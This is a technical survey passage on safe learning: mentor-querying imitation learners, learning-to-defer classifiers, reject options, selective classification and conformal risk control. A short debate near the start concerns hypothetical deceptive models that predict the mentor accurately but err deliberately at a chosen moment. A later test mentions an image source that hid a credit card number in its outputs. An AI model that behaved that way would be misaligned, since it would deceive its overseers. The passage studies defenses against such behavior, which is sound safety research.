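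Kosoy replies with a sketch of an algorithm that makes fewer queries, for a deterministic mentor who chooses between two actions. Let D be an upper limit on the total prior weight of all dangerous models. The learner acts if the models that predict one action outweigh those that predict the other by more than D, or if no remaining model predicts the other. Otherwise it queries the mentor. The number of queries is of order ln(1/D) + D/w. If D is 0.001 and w is one in a million, this is about 1,000 queries instead of a million.

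Christiano agrees that this settles the matter for deterministic mentors, but thinks D/w could well be 2^100 or more. Under a typical prior, a program's weight doubles with each bit cut from its length. A program that predicts the mentor accurately and then errs on purpose at a chosen moment might be 100 bits shorter than the honest model.

Cohen expects the opposite, because such a program must work out the right answer and also decide when to depart from it. Removing the second part should leave a shorter, honest program. Christiano answers that part of a program is not always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a longer one and then run it. They did not resolve this disagreement, and the number of queries may depend on who is right.

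### Restraining a more ambitious agent

The imitator aims only to match its mentor. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes using it to restrain an agent that seeks more reward than the mentor would earn. Penalizing the agent for departing from an ordinary Bayesian prediction of the mentor can fail in new situations, so the proposal penalizes departures from the imitator's lowest estimates of the mentor's action probabilities instead. As long as the true model is among the imitator's top models, these estimates never exceed the true probabilities. An agent that stays within a given KL penalty of the estimates therefore stays within the same penalty of the real mentor, and it can't take any action the mentor would never take.

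The drawback is that sometimes every action carries too high a penalty, and the agent has to ask for help. The estimates are also intractable to compute exactly, and nobody had a tractable approximation when the proposal appeared in 2024. An obvious substitute is the lowest estimate from several trained networks, which the paper advises against relying on where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

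### When no model is exactly right

No program is likely to match a human mentor exactly, and the theorems guarantee nothing unless a model on the list does. If none does, the most probable model might even keep changing forever. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that including a true model (realizability) is often infeasible. They think it plausible that if the best available approximation of the mentor makes a bad event unlikely, the imitator will too, but they don't prove this.

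Some later work relaxes the realizability assumption in other settings. Bengio and colleagues note that when observations are independent, a Bayesian learner's weight settles on the theories closest to the truth, even if none is exactly true. That may not help with rare disasters, because a theory can be the closest overall and still be wrong about them. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) also drops the assumption, but for learners that act in episodes.

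Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study a learner that stops as soon as any policy in a small set disagrees with its own. In the basic version, all these policies fit the expert's recorded actions. In an extension, the expert's policy need not be in the learner's class, and the guarantees weaken gradually as the mismatch grows. But the learner trains on recordings of finite episodes, and the theory ignores any loss after it stops, even though a car that stops on a motorway, for example, may still be in danger.

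*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) replaces realizability with the assumption that s of the available models are safe, though it is not known which. Its algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and is more likely to accept it if even the models that give it the lowest probabilities give it a fairly high one. It abstains after R failed attempts. With s = 1 and R = 1, it behaves like the imitator in the two-model example, except that it abstains with probability 0.2 where the imitator would query the mentor.

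The risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In a small test with 30 prompts, one of three image sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. The algorithm never returned any of those pictures, and its abstention rate fell from 37 per cent with one attempt to zero with four attempts.

This guarantee doesn't require any model to be exactly right, but the algorithm will nearly always abstain unless the safe models often agree. The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time. The risks can add up over a long run, and Kalai and colleagues leave repeated interactions for future work.

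## Classifiers that learn to defer to an expert

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) describe learning to defer for tasks such as bail hearings and medical diagnosis, where a program and a person often share the work. When the classifier defers a case, the expert's answer is final. The expert may be biased or inconsistent, but may also have information the classifier lacks, such as the results of further tests.

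Most of the theory treats cases as independent, so an error on one patient has no effect on the next. The classifier never has to recover from a bad state, and the harm from an error is represented only by the loss the designer assigns to it.

### The deferral loss and the optimal rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the problem its standard form. Let x be the input, y its true label and m the expert's answer. The system consists of a classifier h and a deferral rule r. The classifier decides if r(x) = 0, and the expert decides if r(x) = 1. The deferral loss is

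L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 1} ],

where 1{...} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. This is the error rate of the whole system, whoever makes the errors.

To find the optimal rule, we can take one input at a time. If the classifier decides, it does best to choose the most probable label, and it errs with probability 1 − maxₖ P(y = k | x). If the expert decides, the probability of an error is 1 − P(m = y | x). The loss is lowest if the decision goes to whichever of them is less likely to err, so the system should defer when

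P(m = y | x) ≥ maxₖ P(y = k | x).

Suppose the most probable label for a scan has a probability of 0.7. If the expert is right on 80 per cent of such scans, deferring lowers the chance of an error from 30 to 20 per cent. If the expert is right on only 60 per cent, deferring raises it to 40 per cent, so the classifier should answer. Madras and colleagues give the example of melanomas without pigment. A classifier may be bad at recognizing them, but it should still answer if the doctor is even worse. Classifiers that abstain at a fixed penalty cannot take this into account, because they treat the expert as equally good on every case.

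Training the classifier and the deferral rule together helps if the classifier is too simple to do well everywhere. Suppose there are two groups of patients, and the expert is excellent on the larger one. A simple classifier trained on everyone may fit neither group well. With joint training, the deferral rule can send the larger group to the expert, and the classifier can be fitted mainly to the smaller one. In 200 simulated problems of this kind, Mozannar and Sontag found that joint training raised accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points over a method that trained the two separately.

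A jointly trained classifier may perform poorly on the cases it usually defers. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, consider joint training unsuitable for real use because the classifier may have to decide those cases when the experts are unavailable.

### Unfamiliar inputs

The optimal rule compares two error rates and does not detect unfamiliar inputs. A classifier that has trained on thousands of ambiguous scans and gets 55 per cent of them right should defer to an expert who gets 60 per cent right, even though the scans are familiar. If a scan is unlike anything in the training data, the system has to extrapolate both error rates, and it classifies the scan itself if the extrapolation happens to favour the classifier. Kosoy's agent and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator instead query the mentor when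 plausible hypotheses disagree, which is more likely in unfamiliar situations.

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested two learned deferral methods on photographs of the retina, about 3 per cent of which showed the eye disease glaucoma. They compared these methods with five that defer when the classifier's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. On ordinary images, the learned methods deferred the right ones at first, but as the deferral rate rose, one got worse beyond about 15 per cent and the other beyond about 40 per cent. One of them had learned to defer mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly.

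When Wundram and Baumgartner added noise to the images, the more images the same method deferred, the less accurate it was on the ones it kept, so it was deferring images it would have classified correctly. Some of the uncertainty methods did better on the noisy images. The best of them, SWAG, measures how much the answer varies between slightly different versions of the trained network. But on photographs from an unfamiliar camera, no method classified well enough for a test of deferral to be meaningful.

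The training losses in this test included an adjustable penalty for deferring but no expert answers. The results show that a learned deferral rule can fail on strange images, so they don't show how well a rule would do if it had learned a particular expert's strengths. They also come from one main dataset.

### Surrogate losses and consistency

The deferral loss is hard to minimize directly because it counts errors. A small change in the system's parameters usually leaves the count unchanged and occasionally makes it jump, so a training algorithm has no slope to follow. Researchers therefore minimize a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss.

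Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more label. A network gives every label a score and converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The surrogate loss on a training example is

−log s(y) − 1{m = y} × log s(defer),

where s(y) is the share of the true label. A larger share for the true label always lowers the first term, and a larger share for "defer" lowers the second if the expert was right.

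Let q be the probability that the expert is right on input x. The average loss is lowest when each label k has a share of P(y = k | x)/(1 + q) and "defer" has a share of q/(1 + q). In the example, where the most likely label has probability 0.7 and q is 0.8, the label's share is 0.39 and the share for "defer" is 0.44, so the system defers. Dividing every probability by 1 + q keeps their order, so choosing the option with the largest share reproduces the optimal rule.

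A surrogate with this property is Bayes-consistent, meaning that minimizing it also minimizes the deferral loss. This assumes that the system can represent any function, but a real system searches a limited class of functions, H. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes a 2023 result by Hussein Mozannar and colleagues, who showed that earlier Bayes-consistent surrogates can fail to find a good linear classifier and deferral rule even when an error-free pair exists.

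Two other properties take the hypothesis class H into account. A surrogate is realizable H-consistent if minimizing it within H finds an error-free system whenever H contains one. An H-consistency bound limits how far the deferral loss can be above the best in H, given how far the surrogate is above its own best, and it applies even if no system is error-free. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) point out that such a bound implies Bayes consistency but not realizable H-consistency. They construct a surrogate for several experts that has all three properties.

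Their bound multiplies the surrogate loss's excess over its minimum by the number of labels plus the number of experts. With 100 labels and two experts, a surrogate loss within 0.001 of its minimum guarantees an error rate within 0.102 of the best, ignoring correction terms for the limits of the class.

A system trained with a consistent surrogate can still be unsafe. Consistency connects the surrogate to the deferral loss only on cases from the same source as the training data. And if the deferral loss counts a fatal error and a trivial one equally, a system that minimizes it will weigh them equally too.

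### Several experts

With several experts, the optimal rule finds the expert most likely to be right and defers to them if they are more likely to be right than the best label. The obvious surrogate adds one "defer" label per expert and a loss term for every expert who was right. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show that this surrogate can train badly even though it is consistent.

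Suppose eight identical experts are each right with probability 0.8, and the best label has a probability of 0.7. The surrogate divides every probability by 1 + 8 × 0.8 = 7.4, so the gap between deferring and answering shrinks from 0.056 with one expert to 0.014 with eight. The optimal decision is the same, but a smaller estimation error can reverse it. An example that six of the eight experts get right has seven times its usual weight in training. Training therefore emphasizes easy cases, where most experts agree, over the cases where the choice between answering and deferring matters most.

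One earlier remedy gives credit only to the correct expert with the highest score. This lowers the scores of the other correct experts, so the system may learn to ignore a specialist who is rarely needed. Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate the label probabilities together and each expert's reliability separately. The constant in their consistency bound does not grow with the number of experts if each expert's weight in the loss stays fixed. In their experiments, their method was the only one that stayed stable as they added experts.

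### Counting the expert's answers

Learning to defer uses expert answers in training and again in operation. The standard method needs every expert's answer on every training example, so training with five experts on 100,000 examples requires 500,000 answers.

The algorithm in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) queries at most one expert per example. It keeps a set of deferral rules that still fit the data and picks an expert at random. The more these rules differ in their losses for that expert, the more likely the algorithm is to query the expert. It gives less likely queries more weight so that the selection doesn't bias the estimates.

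If some rule in the class fits perfectly and at least one expert is right on every example, the expected number of queries for n examples is of order √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100,000 examples, √n is about 316. The reduction in queries was smaller in the experiments, but the algorithm matched the standard method's accuracy with fewer than 40 per cent of the queries.

Another way to reduce the number of expert answers needed is to predict the missing ones. Mozannar and Sontag had expert answers for 5,000 images and none for another 50,000. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict when the expert errs, then used its predictions to fill in the missing answers. The table compares the resulting system with one that trains a classifier and a model of the expert separately, and defers to the expert when the expert model is more confident than the classifier. The expert was simulated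 to match an average human annotator and, working alone, was right on 95.2 per cent of images.

| | System accuracy | Deferrals per 1,000 images | Accuracy on images kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training with predicted answers | 96.3% | 483 | 99.2% |
| Comparison of confidence | 95.1% | 205 | 96.1% |

Joint training avoids 12 more errors per 1,000 images but needs 278 more deferrals, or about 23 for each additional error avoided. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what each expert answer costs. Designers can account for this by adding a penalty to the expert's term in the loss, so that the system defers only if the expert's advantage exceeds the penalty.

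Without a penalty for deferring, the number of deferrals can be nearly arbitrary. Mao and colleagues compared their surrogate loss with an older one on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Accuracy was almost the same, at 96.1 and 95.8 per cent, but their system deferred 73 per cent of cases and the older one 21 per cent.

In the standard setting, the system doesn't learn after training, so deferrals grow in proportion to the number of cases. A system that defers 48 per cent of images will still defer 48 per cent after a million images. By contrast, Kosoy's bound on the number of queries grows as the fourth root of the horizon.

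### Experts who tire and answers that need correcting

Fixed deferral rules also assume that the expert's reliability stays the same. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy scans they correctly called healthy fell from 82.7 per cent in the early morning to 71.7 per cent in the late morning. If a classifier gets 78 per cent of healthy scans right, it should defer such scans in the early morning but not in the late morning.

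Mou and colleagues make the optimal deferral rule depend on time, and estimate the expert's current reliability with a network that tracks recent results. Once deployed, the system gets feedback on the expert's accuracy only for the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired expert, it has no new evidence of whether the expert has recovered and must rely on patterns from training. Their method outperformed standard learning to defer on three tasks, all with simulated experts.

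An expert's answer can also be useful even if it is usually wrong. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) let the learner correct the answer before using it. For example, suppose a learner's temperature forecasts have an average squared error of 4. An expert's forecasts are on average 3 degrees too warm and have an average squared error of 10, but subtracting 3 degrees reduces this to 1. If each query adds a penalty of 0.5, the learner should request the expert's forecast only if it can make this correction.

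The learner has to learn the corrections while deciding which answers to buy. Over T rounds, its regret is of order √T log T against a comparison policy that knows all the probabilities. The proof assumes that the learner sees the true outcome after every round and that buying an answer does not affect the outcome. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold when the expert is a surgeon who takes over an operation.

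### When some errors are fatal

The general form of the deferral loss uses costs instead of error counts, so the system should defer if the expected cost of the expert's answer is no higher than that of the best label. Suppose a fatal error costs 1,000 and a minor one costs 1, and one kind of case has the following error rates.

| | All errors | Fatal errors | Expected cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
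| Classifier | 2% | 1% | 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1 = 10.01 |
| Expert | 5% | 0.1% | 0.001 × 1,000 + 0.049 × 1 = 1.049 |

A system that treats all errors equally keeps these cases, because the classifier makes fewer errors than the expert. Weighting errors by severity makes the system defer them, which reduces the expected number of fatal errors in 1,000 cases from ten to one.

The comparison assumes that no other label would have a loss below 10.01. Sometimes a classifier can avoid the more serious error by changing its answer. Suppose missing a disease has a loss of 1,000, a false alarm has a loss of 1, and the disease has a probability of 1 per cent. Answering "healthy" then has an expected loss of 10, and answering "ill" has an expected loss of 0.99. The classifier should answer "ill", which has a slightly lower expected loss than deferring to the expert in the table, though it produces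 a false alarm 99 times in 100.

Alves and colleagues apply cost weighting to applications for bank accounts, of which 1.1 per cent are fraudulent. In their main setting, accepting a fraudulent application costs about 17.5 times as much as rejecting an honest one, so rejecting an application has the lower expected cost when its chance of fraud is above about 5.4 per cent. They multiply each training example's loss by the cost of getting that example wrong. They need only one expert's answer per example, because a single model learns how reliable each expert is.

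A separate program then assigns the cases so that no expert gets more than a set number. Without such limits, an expert who was best at everything would receive every case. In tests with nine simulated fraud analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 per cent on average.

Cost weighting requires an estimate of how often each party makes the expensive error, which is difficult when such errors are rare. In one of the fraud scenarios, a missed fraud costs about 88 times as much as a false alarm, and the simulated analysts miss a fraud in only 0.3 per cent of their decisions. Each analyst's roughly 2,900 recorded decisions therefore include about nine missed frauds. The model has to use these few errors, and those of the other analysts, to learn which frauds each analyst tends to miss.

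The problem is worse in the medical example. Suppose the hospital has 100 records of such cases, with answers from both the classifier and the expert. If their errors are independent, there is about a one in three chance that the records contain no fatal error by either. When they contain none, the estimated costs are about 0.01 for the classifier and 0.05 for the expert, so the cost-weighted system keeps the cases, just like the system that counts errors.

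If n records contain no fatal error, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the fatal rate is below about 3/n. Showing that fatal errors add less than 1 to the expected loss takes about 3,000 such records if the loss from a fatal error is 1,000, and about 3 million if it is a million. If that loss is infinite and both the classifier and the expert sometimes make fatal errors, both expected losses are infinite and the rule can't choose between them. Kosoy's ε-sane mentor avoids this problem only because its fatal rate is zero by definition.

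Collecting these data need not harm anyone, because the classifier and the expert can label old cases whose outcomes are known, and nobody acts on their answers. But someone must judge whether each wrong answer would have been fatal, and the records may not show this.

Even a correct estimate doesn't prevent fatal errors. If the system defers 1,000 of these cases to the expert, the chance of at least one fatal error is 63 per cent. The optimal rule minimizes the average loss given the available decision-makers, but it's possible that neither is safe enough.

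### Deferring during a course of treatment

In medicine, one decision often affects the next. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, point out that a system that considers only immediate results may defer too late, after irreversible harm. Their method, sequential learning to defer, uses a fixed treatment policy from elsewhere and a hospital's records of how its own clinicians treat patients. The system learns from these when to hand a decision to the clinicians, so it doesn't need to experiment on patients.

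At each step, the system compares a plan in which the clinician chooses the current treatment with one in which the machine does. Both plans follow the same deferral rule for the remaining steps. The system defers if the probability that the first plan is better by more than a penalty for deferring, c, exceeds a threshold, τ. To estimate this probability, it draws many models of how patients respond to treatment, each plausible given the records, and calculates the share in which the first plan is better by more than c. It works backwards from the last step so that each comparison allows for later deferrals.

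One test used an artificial patient with eight possible states and 15 steps. One state had a reward of −5, and all the others had a reward of 1. The machine's policy chose badly in three earlier states, which made the bad state more likely. With no deferral cost, the full method deferred in those earlier states. A version based only on immediate rewards did not defer until the patient was already in the bad state.

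Joshi and colleagues also used a diabetes simulator and two case studies based on the records of 32,960 people with HIV. They adapted the two older methods to make a separate decision at each step. The table gives each method's average total reward at its best settings, with the share of steps deferred in brackets.

| | Artificial patient | Diabetes | HIV, first study | HIV, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
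| Machine alone | −1.8 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Expert alone | 5.5 | 34.2 | 14.1 | 5.6 |
| Madras and colleagues | 5.7 (100%) | 35.4 (33%) | 3.3 (40%) | 5.0 (36%) |
| Mozannar and Sontag | 6.4 (47%) | −15.2 (1%) | 3.8 (29%) | 4.7 (42%) |
| Immediate rewards only | 5.6 (100%) | 36.8 (41%) | 9.7 (53%) | 4.6 (34%) |
| Full method | 8.0 (51%) | 36.9 (40%) | 14.8 (34%) | 8.8 (46%) |

The full method had the highest average in every experiment, though its lead over the expert in the first HIV study was within the margin of error. Looking ahead made little difference for diabetes, where the effects of a treatment appear quickly. The "expert" was a computed policy in the diabetes test and a recommended therapy in the HIV studies, so the results don't show how the system would work with practising clinicians.

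The method also has a weakness where a mistake could be fatal, because it counts the models in which deferring is better without considering how much better. Suppose that in one of 20 models the machine's treatment kills the patient, while in the other 19 it is slightly better than the clinician's. The share of models that favor deferring is 0.05, so with τ = 0.1 the machine does not defer. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent would reject the treatment if it considered that one model plausible enough to include.

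As in behavior cloning, the records also cover few of the situations that the machine's own errors lead to, so the models are likely to be least reliable there. DAgger fills this gap by letting the learner make mistakes, which a hospital cannot do.

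## Classifiers that may decline to answer

A classifier with a reject option can decline an input even if no expert is available. The theory replaces the expert's error rate with a cost for declining. That cost must represent the consequences of giving no answer, such as a delay, a repeat test or a car stopping at the roadside. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) treats abstention as deferral to a single expert with a constant cost.

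### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave the optimal rule for declining. Let an error cost 1 and declining cost c. For an input x,

expected cost of the best answer = 1 − maxₖ P(y = k | x)

expected cost of declining = c

so the classifier should answer when maxₖ P(y = k | x) > 1 − c. If c is 0.2, it answers only when its best label has a probability above 0.8. Whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, so the classifier only needs to know which side of the threshold it is on.

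When some errors are worse than others, the classifier should decline to answer if the expected loss of its best answer exceeds the loss from declining. Like the optimal deferral rule, Chow's rule minimizes the average loss but does not limit the chance of a fatal error over many inputs.

The rule also needs the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

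### Coverage and selective risk

The penalty for declining can be hard to set, especially if errors and refusals do different kinds of harm. Designers can instead describe a classifier by its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate on those inputs. A classifier that answers 800 of 1,000 scans and gets 8 of them wrong has a coverage of 80 per cent and a selective risk of 1 per cent.

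Suppose half of all scans are clear, 30 per cent are blurred and 20 per cent are very poor, and the classifier errs on 1 per cent of the clear scans, 10 per cent of the blurred ones and 40 per cent of the very poor ones.

| Scans answered | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50% | 1% |
| Clear and blurred | 80% | 4.4% |
| All | 100% | 11.5% |

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that three ways of stating the goal lead to the same kind of rule. A designer can set a penalty for declining, maximise coverage at a given selective risk, or minimise selective risk at a given coverage. In each case the classifier should answer inputs whose expected loss is below a threshold, and may have to choose at random among those exactly at it. With a target risk of 4 per cent, for example, it answers every clear scan and a random five-sixths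 of the blurred ones.

Selective risk is an average over the cases a classifier answers, so a patient with a blurred scan can face a 10 per cent chance of an error even when the selective risk is 4 per cent. Selective risk also leaves out declined cases, so a classifier can have a selective risk of zero by answering one easy case correctly and declining the rest, regardless of what happens to the patients in the declined cases.

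### Answering only where the rules agree

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) ask how much a classifier can answer if it must never be wrong. They assume that some rule in the learner's class gives the right label for every input, a condition called realizability. The learner keeps every rule in the class that fits all its labelled examples, answers where these rules all agree, and otherwise declines. The correct rule is always among those kept, so any answer they all agree on is right.

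No other strategy that guarantees zero errors can answer more inputs. A strategy that answered an input on which two of the remaining rules differ could be wrong, because the data fit both rules and either could be the true one.

Suppose the braking rules apply to distances from 0 to 1, and the learner has seen the label "brake" at distances up to 0.42 and "drive on" from 0.45 upwards. Every cut-off that fits the data, including the true one, lies between 0.42 and 0.45. The learner brakes up to 0.42, drives on from 0.45 and declines to answer in between, so it never errs.

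The gap soon becomes small. If a learner has 999 labelled distances and receives one new distance, all drawn at random from the same source, the new one can fall in the gap only if it is the closest of all 1,000 to the true cut-off on its own side. At most two of the 1,000 distances have that property, and each is equally likely to be the new one, so the learner declines with probability at most 2/1,000, or 0.2 per cent. A learner that always answered, using any cut-off that fits the data, could err only in the same gap, so abstaining reduces an error rate of up to 0.2 per cent to zero.

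If the learner starts with no labels and sees the right answer after each input, it declines at most 2 ln T of T inputs on average, or about 14 of the first 1,000. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, gives this bound but notes that an adversary who chose the inputs could force the learner to decline every time. CAL, a closely related active learning method, requests a label exactly where the remaining rules disagree. A learner with a mentor could likewise query wherever it would otherwise decline.

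### When coverage grows and when it stays at zero

For a finite class of N rules, coverage always grows towards 100 per cent. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that after n random examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is at least

1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.

With 100 rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees 99.3 per cent coverage. With a million rules, it requires about 69 million examples to guarantee 99 per cent coverage. A learner that always answers needs only about 1,700 examples to get its error rate down to 1 per cent, because its bound depends on ln N instead of N, the number of rules.

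The dependence on N is unavoidable in the worst case. Suppose each rule marks one input as dangerous and the rest as safe, and no two rules mark the same input as dangerous. An example labelled "safe" then eliminates only one rule. Christiano's objection to Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator relies on a similar class of models, in which each decision can expose only one false model.

Infinite classes can be much worse. Suppose a drug is harmful only within some range of doses, and every dose tried so far was harmless. Any untried dose could still fall within a narrow harmful range, so the learner declines them all. If it finds a harmful dose, it can begin to narrow down the two ends of the range, but if there is no harmful range, it will decline every new dose forever.

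This class of rules has a VC dimension of only 2, so VC dimension does not determine whether coverage grows. The measure that does is the star number, the largest number of inputs for which some rule in the class can have its answer changed on any one of them without changing its answers on the others. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) cites a result by Steve Hanneke that the learner can guarantee a shrinking rate of abstention, whatever the source of the inputs, only if the star number is finite. The star number is 2 for the braking rules and infinite for ranges.

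El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which coverage stays at zero even though the training data include both labels. The inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the true rule is a straight line between them. Any new point on an arc lies beyond the chord joining its neighbours in the data, so a line can separate it from the examples on its arc and still fit all the data. The learner therefore declines every new point, however many examples it has, although a learner that always answered would soon be right almost every time.

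El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that coverage does grow for straight-line rules if the inputs come from a finite mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters, though the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features rises. The method is also practical for these rules. The learner adds the new input to its data with one label, then with the other, and checks each time whether a line can still separate the two classes. It declines to answer if both checks succeed.

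With noisy labels, a classifier cannot be certain its answers are correct, because one wrong label can eliminate the true rule. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, therefore aim for a classifier that matches the best rule in the class on the inputs it answers, though that rule may itself make mistakes. Under certain conditions on the noise, the share of declined inputs still shrinks.

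### When the test inputs come from somewhere else

The agreement rule never errs on inputs from a new source, as long as the labelling rule stays the same and is in the class. Coverage may fall, however, because the rules may disagree on more of the new inputs.

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) accept a few errors so that the classifier can answer more often. One of their examples is a lung-scan classifier trained on data from before COVID-19. They let the learner see a batch of unlabelled test inputs before it answers any of them. Without the batch, an adversary could make the learner err repeatedly by resubmitting a single input that it gets wrong.

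The drug example shows how the batch helps. If all past doses were harmless, any harmful range must lie between two neighbouring doses in the data, or beyond the lowest or highest one. Given 1,000 new doses, the agreement rule would decline them all. A learner that uses the batch can instead decline only the doses in gaps that contain more than five of them, and answer "harmless" for the rest. It makes at most five errors, because the true harmful range lies in a single gap.

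Their general algorithm, Rejectron, works for any class with a finite VC dimension.

1. It trains a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. It looks for another rule in the class that fits all these examples but disagrees with the classifier on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only those it has not yet declined.
3. If it finds one, it declines every input on which the two disagree, and repeats step 2.
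4. If it finds none, it answers the remaining inputs with the original classifier.

The true rule fits all the examples, so if the classifier were wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs it answers, the true rule would qualify in step 2 and the algorithm would not have stopped. The classifier also never declines a training example, so it rarely declines new inputs from the same source.

With VC dimension d and n examples of each kind, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the error rate on the test source is at most 2ε and the share of declined inputs from the training source is at most ε, where

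ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For d = 2, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the limits are 8.9 per cent for errors and 4.5 per cent for declined inputs. The error rate here is the share of all test inputs that the learner answers wrongly, so it is lower than the selective risk. If the learner declined 90 per cent of the test inputs, an error rate of 1 per cent would mean that one answer in ten was wrong.

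The learner may decline every test input if the new source is entirely different from the old one. If the sources partly overlap, the share it declines is at most ε plus the total variation distance between them, which is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources with no overlap.

In the worst case, no method can bring the sum of errors on the test source and rejections on the training source below the order of √(d/n). Reducing that sum to 0.00001 with d = 2 would take on the order of 20 billion labels. A designer who mainly cares about errors can use far fewer labels by tolerating more rejections. Ignoring constants and logarithms, about a million labels would allow an error rate of 0.00001 if the learner could decline 20 per cent of inputs from the training source.

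Waiting for a batch suits a website that screens images once a day and can remove one later, but not a surgical robot, which can't undo a cut when a later batch shows that the case was unusual.

### What conformal risk control guarantees

The agreement rule and Rejectron depend on a known class of rules. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that can set a threshold for any trained classifier. The method extends conformal prediction, which CRSAIL used to calibrate its queries.

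The designer collects n labelled calibration examples that the classifier did not train on and chooses a limit α. The algorithm then picks the lowest confidence threshold at which

(wrong answers + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where declined examples do not count as wrong. With n = 999 and α = 0.01, it allows up to nine wrong answers. The extra 1 treats the next input as an error, to be on the safe side. If the calibration examples and the next input are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the probability that the classifier answers the next input wrongly is at most α.

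This works because raising the threshold can never add a wrong answer. It can, however, raise selective risk. If a classifier gives ten answers and one is wrong, raising the threshold may remove five right answers, which increases selective risk from 10 to 20 per cent. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to such cases. The bound on selective risk becomes α plus about 2K/(n + 1) for small α, where K is the expected value of the largest shift in the threshold, counted in ranked examples, when one example is left out. With K = 1 and n = 100,000, the extra term is 0.00002, negligible if α is 0.01 but twice α if α is 0.00001.

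Exchangeability fails when conditions change. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. Each method predicts a range that should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time, and the percentage that do is called coverage. On familiar inputs, the conformal methods had coverage of at least 94.6 per cent on every dataset. On inputs outside the training conditions, such as concrete older than any tested specimen, the 11 methods that always answer had average coverage between 40 and 75 per cent. The only method that could abstain declined 85 per cent of these inputs on average, and its coverage stayed close to 95 per cent on the rest. On old concrete, however, it gave few answers and its coverage was only 67 per cent.

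### Certifying 1,000 decisions

A low selective risk may still be far too high for a run of decisions with irreversible errors. With a selective risk of 0.1 per cent, a classifier has only a 37 per cent chance of giving 1,000 answers without an error, as with the 1,000-step machine. For a 99 per cent chance, its selective risk p can be at most about 0.001 per cent, since (1 − p)^1,000 must be at least 0.99.

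To certify such a rate, a designer can fix the classifier and its threshold, then check its answers on fresh random inputs. As with the hospital's records, n answers without an error give 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n, since (1 − 3/n)^n is about 0.05. Certifying a rate of 0.00001 therefore takes about 300,000 answers without an error.

| Chance of no error in 1,000 answers | Highest error rate allowed | Error-free labels needed |
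|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0001 | 28,000 |
| 99% | 0.00001 | 300,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 3 million |

Only answered inputs count, so a classifier with a coverage of 80 per cent needs about 375,000 test inputs to produce 300,000 answers. If one of those answers is wrong, the test requires about 470,000 answers. The test is also hard to pass, because a classifier with an error rate of exactly 0.00001 would give 300,000 answers without an error only 5 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, a classifier needs an error rate nearly 30 times lower than the 0.00001 the test is meant to establish.

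Conformal risk control can use fewer labels than the test with 300,000, but its guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples the designer might have drawn, including lucky ones that make a bad classifier look good. With α = 0.00001, it needs at least 99,999 calibration examples, and with exactly that many it permits no wrong answers on them. Averaged over those possible samples, the chance of a wrong answer somewhere in the next 1,000 inputs is then at most 1 per cent. The test with 300,000 labels limits the chance of being misled by a lucky sample to 5 per cent.

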